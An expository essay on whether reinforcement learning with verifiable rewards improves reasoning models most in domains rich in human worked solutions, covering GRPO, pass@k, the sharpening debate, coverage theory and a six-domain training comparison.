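# Do reasoning models improve most where humans have written the most worked solutions?

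## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and the sharpening view

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often at length, before answering. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made these models widely known, mostly through their results in mathematics and programming. People have also put a great many worked solutions in both subjects on the web, such as textbook exercises with every line filled in, forum answers, and commented code. Researchers disagree about whether having so many worked solutions explains the models' results, and much of the disagreement is about what reinforcement learning does to a language model.

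### From text to reasoning model

To build a reasoning model, a developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and code, the pretraining corpus. Given a mathematics problem, the resulting base model writes a plausible continuation, which is occasionally a correct solution.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may follow, in which the developer trains the model to imitate full solutions to a set of problems. These solutions can be written by people or by a stronger model, and training on a stronger model's solutions is called distillation. DeepSeek popularised a "zero" recipe that skips SFT and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

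The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, usually abbreviated RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The developer needs only problems and a program that can check a final answer. For each problem the model produces a group of attempts, commonly eight or sixteen. The checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code against a set of tests, and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0. It ignores the steps in between. An update then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, the most common algorithm of this family, the weight on attempt *i* is

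A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose one attempt in eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct attempt gets a weight of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every weight is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group and point out that the problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. This is most likely to happen on the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most.

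In this last stage, the model trains on its own solutions and no human ones, so training can only reinforce a good solution that the model has already produced.

### Counting attempts

To find out what a model can produce at all, as opposed to what it usually produces, researchers let it try many times. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

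pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With *p* = 0.05, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 40% and pass@100 is over 99%. Experimenters don't know *p*, so they draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. They then average the estimates over all problems in a test.

The average can behave oddly. Take an invented test of two problems and a model before and after training:

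| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who asks once, but the untrained model is better for someone who is willing to ask 256 times and can recognise a right answer.

### The sharpening view

Results from real models closely resemble this table, and they are the main evidence for the view that reinforcement learning only "sharpens" a model. Sharpening means raising the probability of correct solutions that the base model could already produce, without adding new ones.

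A formula shows why one might expect it. Many training recipes reward the model for correct answers and charge it a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the base model itself. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, set out this objective and its ideal end state, which up to a normalising constant is

π_trained(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r(y, x) / β).

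Here *y* is a complete attempt at problem *x*, π is the probability a model gives to it, *r* is the reward, and β sets the size of the penalty. Training multiplies the probability the model already gives each attempt, so an attempt with probability zero stays at zero however large its reward. Other recipes drop the penalty, and the formula no longer applies to them, but they still cannot reinforce an attempt the model never samples.

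"Sharpening" also has narrower meanings. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use it for a process in which a model evaluates its own outputs, with no outside check. Mittal and colleagues reserve "distribution sharpening" for training that makes a model's already likely outputs more likely. They found that this gave limited and unstable gains on mathematics, while rewarding correct answers gave steady ones. That result counts against the narrow version of the idea but not the broader one, which assumes that a checker picks the correct attempts out of the base model's own output.

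*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the central study. It compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions of the same models trained with RLVR, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems at one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose, the base models caught up and then overtook them on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

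They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through 450 steps of GRPO on competition mathematics. The figures are percentages, for held-out problems of the same kind (Omni-MATH) and for an easier standard test (MATH500):

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
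| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the harder test, accuracy at one attempt nearly tripled, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Most of the improvement came in the first third of training, and most of the loss came later. On MATH500, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts after 150 steps, so the base model's advantage at many attempts was not present from the start of training.

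Averages could hide newly solved problems, so Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of a programming test, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

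Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model may get a thousand tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 rarely solved questions. Guessing is less of a concern for code, because a program that passes a full set of tests is hard to produce by chance. The curves for code also crossed.

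Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted gains and losses more fully. No output of a language model has a probability of exactly zero, so they treated a correct answer as reachable if the model gave it often enough to show up within a fixed number of attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They mainly studied ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. For its second version, 2,388 correct answers were reachable both before and after that training, 175 only before, and 48 only after. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight models they tabulated, though only slightly for some of the larger ones, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which lost 23 and gained 16.

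ProRL started from a small model that had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, not from a base model in the strict sense.

### How general the finding is

These 2025 results come from open models, most of them small. In the slides of a later talk, Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community. They added only a preliminary test on Mistral's Magistral Medium, which they called near-frontier. Since then, researchers have mostly reproduced the crossover and argued about what it means.

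Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. On MATH-500, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%, which is the familiar pattern. They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Their explanation is that ordinary training concentrates on problems where pass@256 has no room left to improve. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated *p* of 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further practice on it can only narrow the range of solutions the model produces. When they trained only on problems where every attempt in the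 group had failed, using a rule that still penalises failed attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

A defender of the sharpening view can reply that a model may fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time, so some of the "new" solutions may have been possible before, but rare. The experiment cannot fully separate new solutions from rare ones, though the difference may not matter much in practice.

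Liu (2026) offers a theoretical defence in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, which treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies and training as a shift of weight among them. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in average accuracy must lower accuracy on at least one problem. The crossover follows if, in addition, the hardest problems depend on strategies that do worse than average overall. Liu also gives a case where the second condition fails and no crossover occurs. How often real models meet these conditions is an empirical question.

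A third group of results concerns solutions put together from parts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned two functions, *f* and *g*, separately and then learned through reinforcement learning to compute *f(g(x))*, a combination it had never seen. This looks like more than sharpening. In Qu's own tests on three small models, however, models that carried out every part reliably still failed to improve when they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples of the combination was enough to get learning started. On this account, whether reinforcement learning goes beyond sharpening depends on the state of the model when that training begins.

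### Three kinds of written record

If reinforcement learning works on what the base model can already do, where did that ability come from? People leave very different kinds of written record, so it isn't enough to say that the model read a lot about a subject. One of the AIME problems in Yue and colleagues' paper shows the difference. In a town of 900 residents, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. If 437 residents own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four?

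A worked solution records the steps from problem to answer:

> Let X residents own all four things and Y own exactly one. Counting people gives Y + 437 + 234 + X = 900, so Y + X = 229. Counting things gives Y + 2·437 + 3·234 + 4X = 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = 2024, so Y + 4X = 448. Subtracting the first result from the second gives 3X = 219, so X = 73.

The entry "73" in an answer key is an example of a bare answer. Bare answers in other fields include the final score of a football match, "1–0" at the end of a chess game, and "appeal dismissed" in a court register. Text about the subject includes an encyclopedia article on the counting principle involved or a newspaper report on the competition.

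A model trained to predict a worked solution practices every step. From an answer key it can learn only the final answer, and from an article it can learn vocabulary, facts and perhaps a general rule. Answer keys are still useful in reinforcement learning because a checker can use them to grade the model's answers. A domain can have many checkable outcomes but few worked solutions. Chess, for example, has an enormous number of recorded results and a fair amount of commentary, but few records of a player's full reasoning move by move. Some texts also fall between these categories. A court's reasoned judgment gives the steps as well as the outcome, even if it leaves out the approaches the judges tried and abandoned.

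Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to this problem, selected from 2,048 samples, as an example of a correct solution. It reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors cancel. It gives the sum of the four ownership figures as 1924 instead of 2024, and later gives another sum as 805 instead of 905. A checker that looks only at the final answer would reward this solution in full. The hand inspection of hard problems is therefore good evidence that the base model finds the right approach, but somewhat weaker evidence that it can carry it out.

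### The argument, step by step

Sharpening implies that gains track the number of human worked solutions only if several further premises hold. Below, "coverage" means the probability the base model gives to correct solutions of a problem, and "gain" means the model's accuracy after reinforcement learning minus its accuracy before, in percentage points.

1. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers raises the probability of correct solutions that the base model can already produce, and adds few or none.
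2. The gain in a domain therefore depends on the base model's coverage of that domain's problems.
3. Coverage comes from worked solutions in the pretraining corpus, and bare answers or text about the subject do little to produce it. (Open.)
4. Coverage does not cross between domains: worked solutions in mathematics do not give a model coverage in, say, law. (Open.)
5. Text written by models does not replace human text as a source of coverage. (Open.)
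6. Human worked solutions are plentiful in mathematics and mainstream programming and scarce in most other domains.
7. So, other things being equal, gains are large in mathematics and mainstream programming and small elsewhere.

The first premise is the one disputed above, but the argument can still hold if training adds some new solutions, as long as most of the gain comes from old ones. The second premise is more complicated, because a model that already solves nearly every problem on its first attempt has little room to improve, and the gain to expect from a given coverage takes some working out.

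The third premise has some early support. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems, once by imitating solutions and once by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, imitation raised pass@256 from 63.2% to 66.9%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.2%. On the two AIME tests, though, reinforcement learning also beat the base model, by one problem and by two out of 30. Worked solutions can therefore produce coverage, but the experiment does not show that they are necessary. If a model can learn the parts of a solution from ordinary text and assemble them itself, as the *f(g(x))* result suggests, then a domain could have good coverage with hardly any complete written solutions.

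If the fourth premise fails, the prediction is much weaker. Arithmetic, careful case analysis and the habit of checking earlier steps are useful in many subjects, and a model might learn them all from mathematics. Experiments that train a single model in six domains provide direct evidence on this.

The fifth premise already looks doubtful as stated. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested, as expected if distillation expanded its coverage. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 with very little model-written text. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points,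 while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The premise could be weakened to say that the teacher got its own ability from human solutions and is passing them on indirectly. That claim would fail if a teacher did well in a domain where humans had written few solutions.

The conclusion also depends on the qualifier "other things being equal". Mathematics and programming have many worked solutions, but they also rank high in checkability, the ease and reliability with which a program can check whether an answer is right. Either property could explain large gains in these subjects. Separating the two explanations requires domains that have few written solutions but an easy, reliable check, or many written solutions but no good way to check a new one.

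## What size of gain the sharpening view predicts

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely, the gain in a domain should depend on how likely those solutions were before training. Gains should be largest on problems the model solves some of the time, because it has no successes to reinforce on problems it never solves and no room to improve on problems it always solves.

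### Coverage

Huang and colleagues gave coverage an exact form. For each problem *x* they take y*(x), the response to which the base model gives the highest probability, and define a coverage coefficient:

C = average over problems of 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x).

A low C means good coverage. Any method that sharpens a model by sampling from it provably needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C.

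Their setting has no outside checker, so the target is the response the model itself scores highest. With a checker, the natural replacement for that response's probability is *p(x)*, the total probability of all correct solutions to the problem. C then becomes the average of 1/*p(x)* across problems, where 1/*p(x)* is the average number of attempts needed for one success on a given problem.

C can differ greatly even when accuracy is about the same. If a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and another once in a thousand, its accuracy on the pair is about 25%, and C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501. If it solves each of two problems a quarter of the time, its accuracy is also 25%, but C is 4.

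A model can still learn when coverage is low, but training requires generating more responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a simplified class of language models and distinguished the number of graded answers a training method needs from the number of responses it has to generate. A method that deliberately tries unusual responses can need few graded answers even with poor coverage. But the number of responses it generates can't fall below the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that depends on the penalty for drifting from the base model. Popular training algorithms don't explore deliberately and find good responses only by chance, so poor coverage increases both the graded answers and the generated responses they need.

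The link from the pretraining corpus to coverage comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. They define a coverage profile,

Cov_N = Pr[ π_corpus(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N ],

which is the chance that a response drawn from the corpus is at least N times less likely under the model than in the corpus. Small values are good. They proved that next-token prediction pushes a model towards a good profile, so that it inherits the coverage of its corpus. If one in ten of the answers to some kind of question in the corpus is correct, the trained model should also produce correct answers at a rate that a reasonable number of attempts can find.

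This supports the idea that written records matter, but it assumes that the corpus covers the task. It doesn't settle whether coverage has to come from complete worked solutions. The proof that coverage is necessary and sufficient also applies to picking the best of N samples. For GRPO, some form of coverage is only thought to be necessary.

### A toy model of the gain

A deliberately crude model, offered only as an illustration, turns coverage into a gain. A base model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt. During training it makes N attempts, and if at least one succeeds, it masters the problem completely. If none succeeds, nothing changes. The expected gain is

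gain = 1 − (1 − p)^N − p.

For N = 16 the results are:

| Success per attempt before training | Expected gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 71 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 10 |

The curve rises to a peak gain of 78 points at *p* of about 17%, then falls. When *p* is very small, the gain is close to (N − 1)·*p*, so ten times the coverage brings nearly ten times the gain. To the right of the peak, the gain is whatever the model had left to learn.

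The best-documented domain therefore won't necessarily gain the most. If a model starts at 70% in school mathematics and 15% on an obscure puzzle, the toy model predicts a gain of 30 points for mathematics and 78 for the puzzle. A larger gain on the puzzle would not refute the sharpening view, though the initial 15% would still need explaining. The position of the hump also depends on the number of attempts. With 256 attempts instead of 16, a problem with *p* = 1% gains 91 points.

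In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) measured a hump in a real model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on school competition problems and compared its success rate on each problem before and after. Among training problems, those the model had solved about 40% of the time improved most, by 45 percentage points. Among test problems, those it had solved about 60% of the time improved most, by around 35 points. Success rates changed little on problems the model had almost never or almost always solved. Training made only two previously unsolved training problems solvable, and no previously unsolved test problems. The measured hump is lower than the toy model's and peaks at a higher starting success rate, which is unsurprising, since a real model doesn't learn to solve a problem reliably from a single success.

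The toy model's largest omission is that it doesn't let learning carry over from one problem to another. The real model improved on the test problems even though it never practised on them. The toy model also doesn't allow for losing a solution, which happens in real models.

A more faithful calculation gives an unexpected result. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out how the probability of success changes under an idealised GRPO with a penalty for drifting. If the base model's probability is *p*₀ and the current one is *p*, the next one is

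p_next = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1 / (β·√(p(1 − p) + ε)))),

where β is the weight of the penalty and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Success always settles above *p*₀, provided *p*₀ is not zero. With *p*₀ = 1%, β = 1 and ε = 0.00001, a single round takes it to 99.6%, because GRPO gives rare successes very large weights.

Under this formula, low coverage is hardly an obstacle, but the formula assumes that the trainer knows the exact average reward, which would take unlimited attempts. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the trouble in practice comes from small samples. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct one.

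### How often a group carries a signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and the same is true when all succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the name "silent groups" for these cases. With K attempts per group, the chance that a group is not silent is

signal = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

*Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and shows that the chance is highest at *p* = 50% and rises with group size. At *p* = 5%, about 66% of groups of eight are silent. At *p* = 20%, 41% of groups of four are silent, but only 3% of groups of sixteen are.

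Unlike the toy gain, the signal is symmetrical. With K = 16, a problem with a 90% success rate and one with a 10% success rate both give a signal in 81% of groups, but the first has only 10 points left to gain. A domain can therefore provide plenty of signal and still improve only slightly.

Ellison and colleagues also measured the share of groups that carried a signal during training with eight attempts per problem. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it was 46% in mathematics and 37% in a mixture of logic, ordering and graph puzzles. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it was 53% and 43%. The difference fits the idea that mathematics provides more training signal, but it is modest, and the counts don't distinguish groups that were all wrong from groups that were all right.

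### A threshold of successes

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) directly tested how many successes training needs. They trained small language models from scratch on a pretraining corpus they wrote entirely themselves, made up of nine million short puzzle games. In a typical game, the player must open a locked chest with a nearby key or hammer. The key usually works, but sometimes the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is usually the better choice.

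The experimenters varied how often the corpus contained that timely switch, from one in 23 of the decisions that followed two failures to one in 23,000, and then applied GRPO. At one in 23, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the base model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

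One number, computed before training, predicted which runs would succeed. If *q* is the chance that an attempt switches in time and wins, the expected number of successful groups is

S = sum over all groups in the run of [1 − (1 − q)^K].

The expected number of successful groups is the first part of the toy formula, added up over a whole run. With about 35 expected successful groups, a run had an even chance of learning the switch. About one run in ten learned it with about 10 groups, and about nine in ten learned it with about 80. Below the threshold, training sharpened the old habit of using the key, while above it the model learned a general rule and usually applied it to all nine kinds of obstacle in the test.

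The apparent limit was partly due to the training budget. When the experimenters gave the one-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, close to the predicted 15.1. Nobody has shown that the same threshold holds elsewhere, but if it does, a run with groups of eight would need about 60 groups at *q* = 10%, 4,400 at 0.1% and 44,000 at 0.01%. A developer with enough computing power could then make up for having few written solutions.

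A defender of sharpening can fairly object to the word "discovery", since the base models already switched occasionally. Another result is harder for the sharpening view to explain. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The gain depended on success with the skill anywhere in the run rather than on each problem. If real domains share skills in this way, counting the worked solutions in each domain separately would miss much of the relevant material.

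The figure of 35 is specific to this training recipe and puzzle world, which is very simple and uses models with at most 85 million parameters. Across twelve changes to the recipe, the number of groups needed varied, but the number of successful groups still predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems.

### Complete solutions and component skills

Qu measures a base model's readiness for training in two ways. The first is how often the model samples a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest practical k. The second is how reliably it carries out each component skill when told which step to take, scored by its weakest skill.

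When the model has the skills a problem needs and often produces complete solutions, Qu expects amplification, meaning that pass@1 rises a lot while pass@k at large k changes little. When the model has the skills but very rarely produces a complete solution, its difficulty is in combining them. Training may then fail because the model never succeeds even once, but if it works, pass@k should rise at both small and large k. When the model lacks the skills too, it needs more teaching first. A model that solves problems but fails tests of the skills they supposedly require is probably using another method, such as a memorised answer or a shortcut.

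Qu's experiment used two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. The models below could do each operation almost perfectly. They differed in how many worked examples of mixed sequences they had seen before reinforcement learning. Figures are percentages on held-out problems, in order of starting accuracy:

| Model | Mixed examples seen | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
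|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 31.1 | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 | 86.8 | 53.3 | 97.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 97.9 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

The gain at one attempt rises and then falls, as in the toy model. Since a few hundred worked examples were enough for a task this simple, the number of solutions on the web may matter much less above some low level.

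Google's Gemma was also an exception. Without any mixed examples, it solved no held-out problem in 64 attempts, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A model can therefore fail every test problem and still solve just enough training problems for reinforcement learning to work. Qu also notes that the experiments do not show that measuring component skills gives better predictions than measuring complete solutions.

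### Four tests

The sharpening argument makes separate predictions about four things that an experimenter can measure.

The number of worked solutions affects the predicted in-domain gain only through *p*, the base model's starting accuracy. Few solutions should mean a low *p*, and a low *p* should mean a small gain. If a domain has few worked solutions but a large gain, one of these two steps is wrong, and we can use *p* to tell which. If the base model already succeeded fairly often, it learned to solve those problems from something other than worked solutions in that domain. If it almost never succeeded, training produced a larger gain from rare successes than the toy model allows.

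Cross-domain gain tests whether coverage helps only within its own domain. If it does, training on mathematics alone should do little for law or logic puzzles. Early results suggest otherwise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on just eight mathematics problems raised its MATH-500 score by 32.1 points, while training on eight science problems raised it by 32.3. A larger mathematics-trained Qwen model gained 21 points on MATH-500 from eight graph puzzles. Either the skills transfer very well, or much of the gain has little to do with the subject of the training problems.

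The number of training problems a model needs is a less direct test. If the model already has the ability, a few problems should bring it out, while building a new ability should take many. Rahman and colleagues varied the training set from 8 to 2,048 problems and ranked three domains by their likely presence in pretraining text, with mathematics high, science moderate and graph puzzles low. For Qwen models, the size of the training set made almost no difference in mathematics and science but did affect results in graph puzzles. Llama models, which had seen less mathematics, needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

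This pattern fits the sharpening view, with some reservations. The ranking of domains rests on judgment rather than a count, and Qwen and Llama differ in more than their pretraining text. On graph puzzles, the 882-problem run was also no better than the eight-problem run when the model in the smaller run had mastered its training set, and any advantage came later. The Llama runs also complicate the idea of coverage. Llama reached full marks on its eight training problems faster than Qwen did, but often through steps that did not support the answer. The checker counted these solutions as successes, but the model learned little from them that it could use elsewhere.

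For pass@k at large k, the strict sharpening view predicts no rise in any domain, and Zhou's analysis explains why a fall is likely. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, and training makes it commit entirely to one approach. Committing to a correct approach raises pass@1 by 99 points but pass@256 by only 8, while committing to a wrong one lowers pass@1 by 1 point and pass@256 by 92. Losses should therefore be concentrated among problems that the base model solves occasionally, which by Zhou's cut-offs means between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Domains where the model has no coverage, or that it has already mastered, should show little loss. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports experiments in which losses were smaller on the easiest and hardest tests than on those in the middle.

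A fall in pass@k at large k doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Training shifted the probabilities of opening moves 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps, and the trained model could still carry out the approaches it had stopped choosing. Interventions on the opening moves restored up to 38% of the solution coverage without reducing pass@1. A rise at large k is stronger evidence against sharpening than a fall is for it, though it is still hard to tell new solutions from rare ones.

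### What is hard to measure

Outsiders can't count the worked solutions behind most released models because the developers keep the training corpora closed. Even when the text is open, the coverage profile depends on the true probability of each response in the corpus, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *The Coverage Principle* that nobody can generally calculate this. Researchers instead use substitutes such as the number of tokens on a subject or the number of public repositories in a programming language, but both include other text along with worked solutions. A million pages of legal news would raise the token count for law but might add no legal reasoning. An experimenter can avoid the corpus by measuring *p* directly, but that tests only whether gains follow coverage, not whether coverage follows written solutions.

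Gains in percentage points can mislead when domains start at different accuracies. A rise from 40% to 70% is a gain of 30 points and a rise from 80% to 90% is a gain of 10, but each closes half of the distance to a perfect score. Reporting the starting accuracy along with the gain helps prevent the worst mistakes in comparing domains.

Some gains come from learning the format of an answer. A base model may solve a problem but fail to put the result where the checker reads it, or keep writing after the answer. A few updates can fix this, and accuracy then jumps in every subject at once. That could explain part of the similar gains from mathematics and science training. Rahman and colleagues used instruction-tuned Llama models for their main experiments because the base versions did not follow the required format reliably. They also cite earlier reports that random or incorrect rewards sometimes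 improve a model as much as correct ones do. Gains from such rewards cannot come from the checker selecting good solutions. Careful experiments therefore need a baseline with a suitable prompt and, ideally, a control run with meaningless rewards.

Multiple-choice questions cause a related problem. With four options, guessing alone gives *p* = 25%, which is enough for 90% of groups of eight to carry a signal. Many tests in medicine and law have this form, so their scores can overstate coverage, and training on them can reward lucky guesses.

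### Written solutions or easy checking?

Sorting domains by their supply of worked solutions and by their checkability shows where the two explanations for large gains part ways:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many worked solutions | Competition mathematics; programming in Python and other mainstream languages | Reasoned court judgments; published medical cases; mathematical proofs in ordinary prose |
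| Few worked solutions | Programs in little-used languages; computer-checked proofs; generated puzzles and search games | Original scientific research; financial decisions whose reasoning nobody wrote down |

Gains should be large across the top row if written solutions drive them, and down the left column if checking does. Both explanations predict large gains at the top left and small ones at the bottom right, so results in those two cells can't show which is right.

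The top right cell is of limited use. Without a reliable check, a developer can't run ordinary RLVR in the domain, so a small gain may only mean that little training took place. Experimenters can instead train on mathematics and see whether performance in law or medicine improves, or replace the real task with exam questions that have an answer key. A medical exam question belongs in the left column, though, because its answer can be checked reliably, unlike a treatment plan.

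At the bottom left, training is possible and the two explanations disagree. Large gains there would favour checking. But it is hard to say which domains have few worked solutions. A program in a rare language often closely resembles one in Python, and a computer-checked proof may follow a textbook argument. If skills carry over, a model can draw on many more solutions than those written in the domain itself. Developers can also create worked solutions where none existed, by using a checking program to collect a model's correct solutions and training the next model on them. Generated puzzles with unusual rules come closest to a clean test, provided that experimenters first measure how often the base model solves them.

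## One model trained in six domains

The most direct way to compare domains is to train one base model the same way in each. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* for mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. They drew 3,000 problems at random from each domain of Guru, their dataset of 92,000 problems with checkable answers. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on each set separately, and on all 18,000 problems together.

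Every run used GRPO with sixteen attempts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the base model, and continued until accuracy levelled off. Cheng and colleagues describe mathematics, code and science as common in pretraining data, and logic, simulation and tables as rare. If they are right, the sharpening argument predicts large gains in mathematics and code and small ones in logic, simulation and tables.

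### How Guru checks answers

All six domains have an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 or 0.

| Domain | Training problems | Check | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | Compares the final answer with the known one; algebra software accepts equivalent expressions | MATH500, AMC, AIME 2024 |
| Code | Programming problems from contests and practice sites, in Python | Runs the program on up to eight test cases, all of which must pass | HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench |
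| Science | University-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology | A 1.5-billion-parameter language model judges whether the answer agrees with the reference | SuperGPQA |
| Logic | Zebra, ordering and graph puzzles; ARC-style puzzles about coloured grids | Every element of the answer must match | ARC-AGI, ordering puzzles, Zebra puzzles |
| Simulation | Predicting what a Python program outputs, or which input it received, without running it | Exact match | CodeI/O |
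| Tables | Questions about one or more tables with nested headers | Same program as for mathematics | HiTab, MultiHiertt |

Science is the only domain where a model judges the answers, and Cheng and colleagues call that check noisier than the others. Answers in Guru's six domains can therefore be checked nearly equally well, while the supply of written solutions varies.

Simulation is a useful case because it has plenty of related text but few worked solutions. The web contains an enormous amount of Python, but people seldom write down what happens to each variable as a program runs.

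### Gains inside and outside the training domain

Each row below is a version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on one domain, and each column is a test domain. The figures are percentage-point gains over the base model.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
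| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

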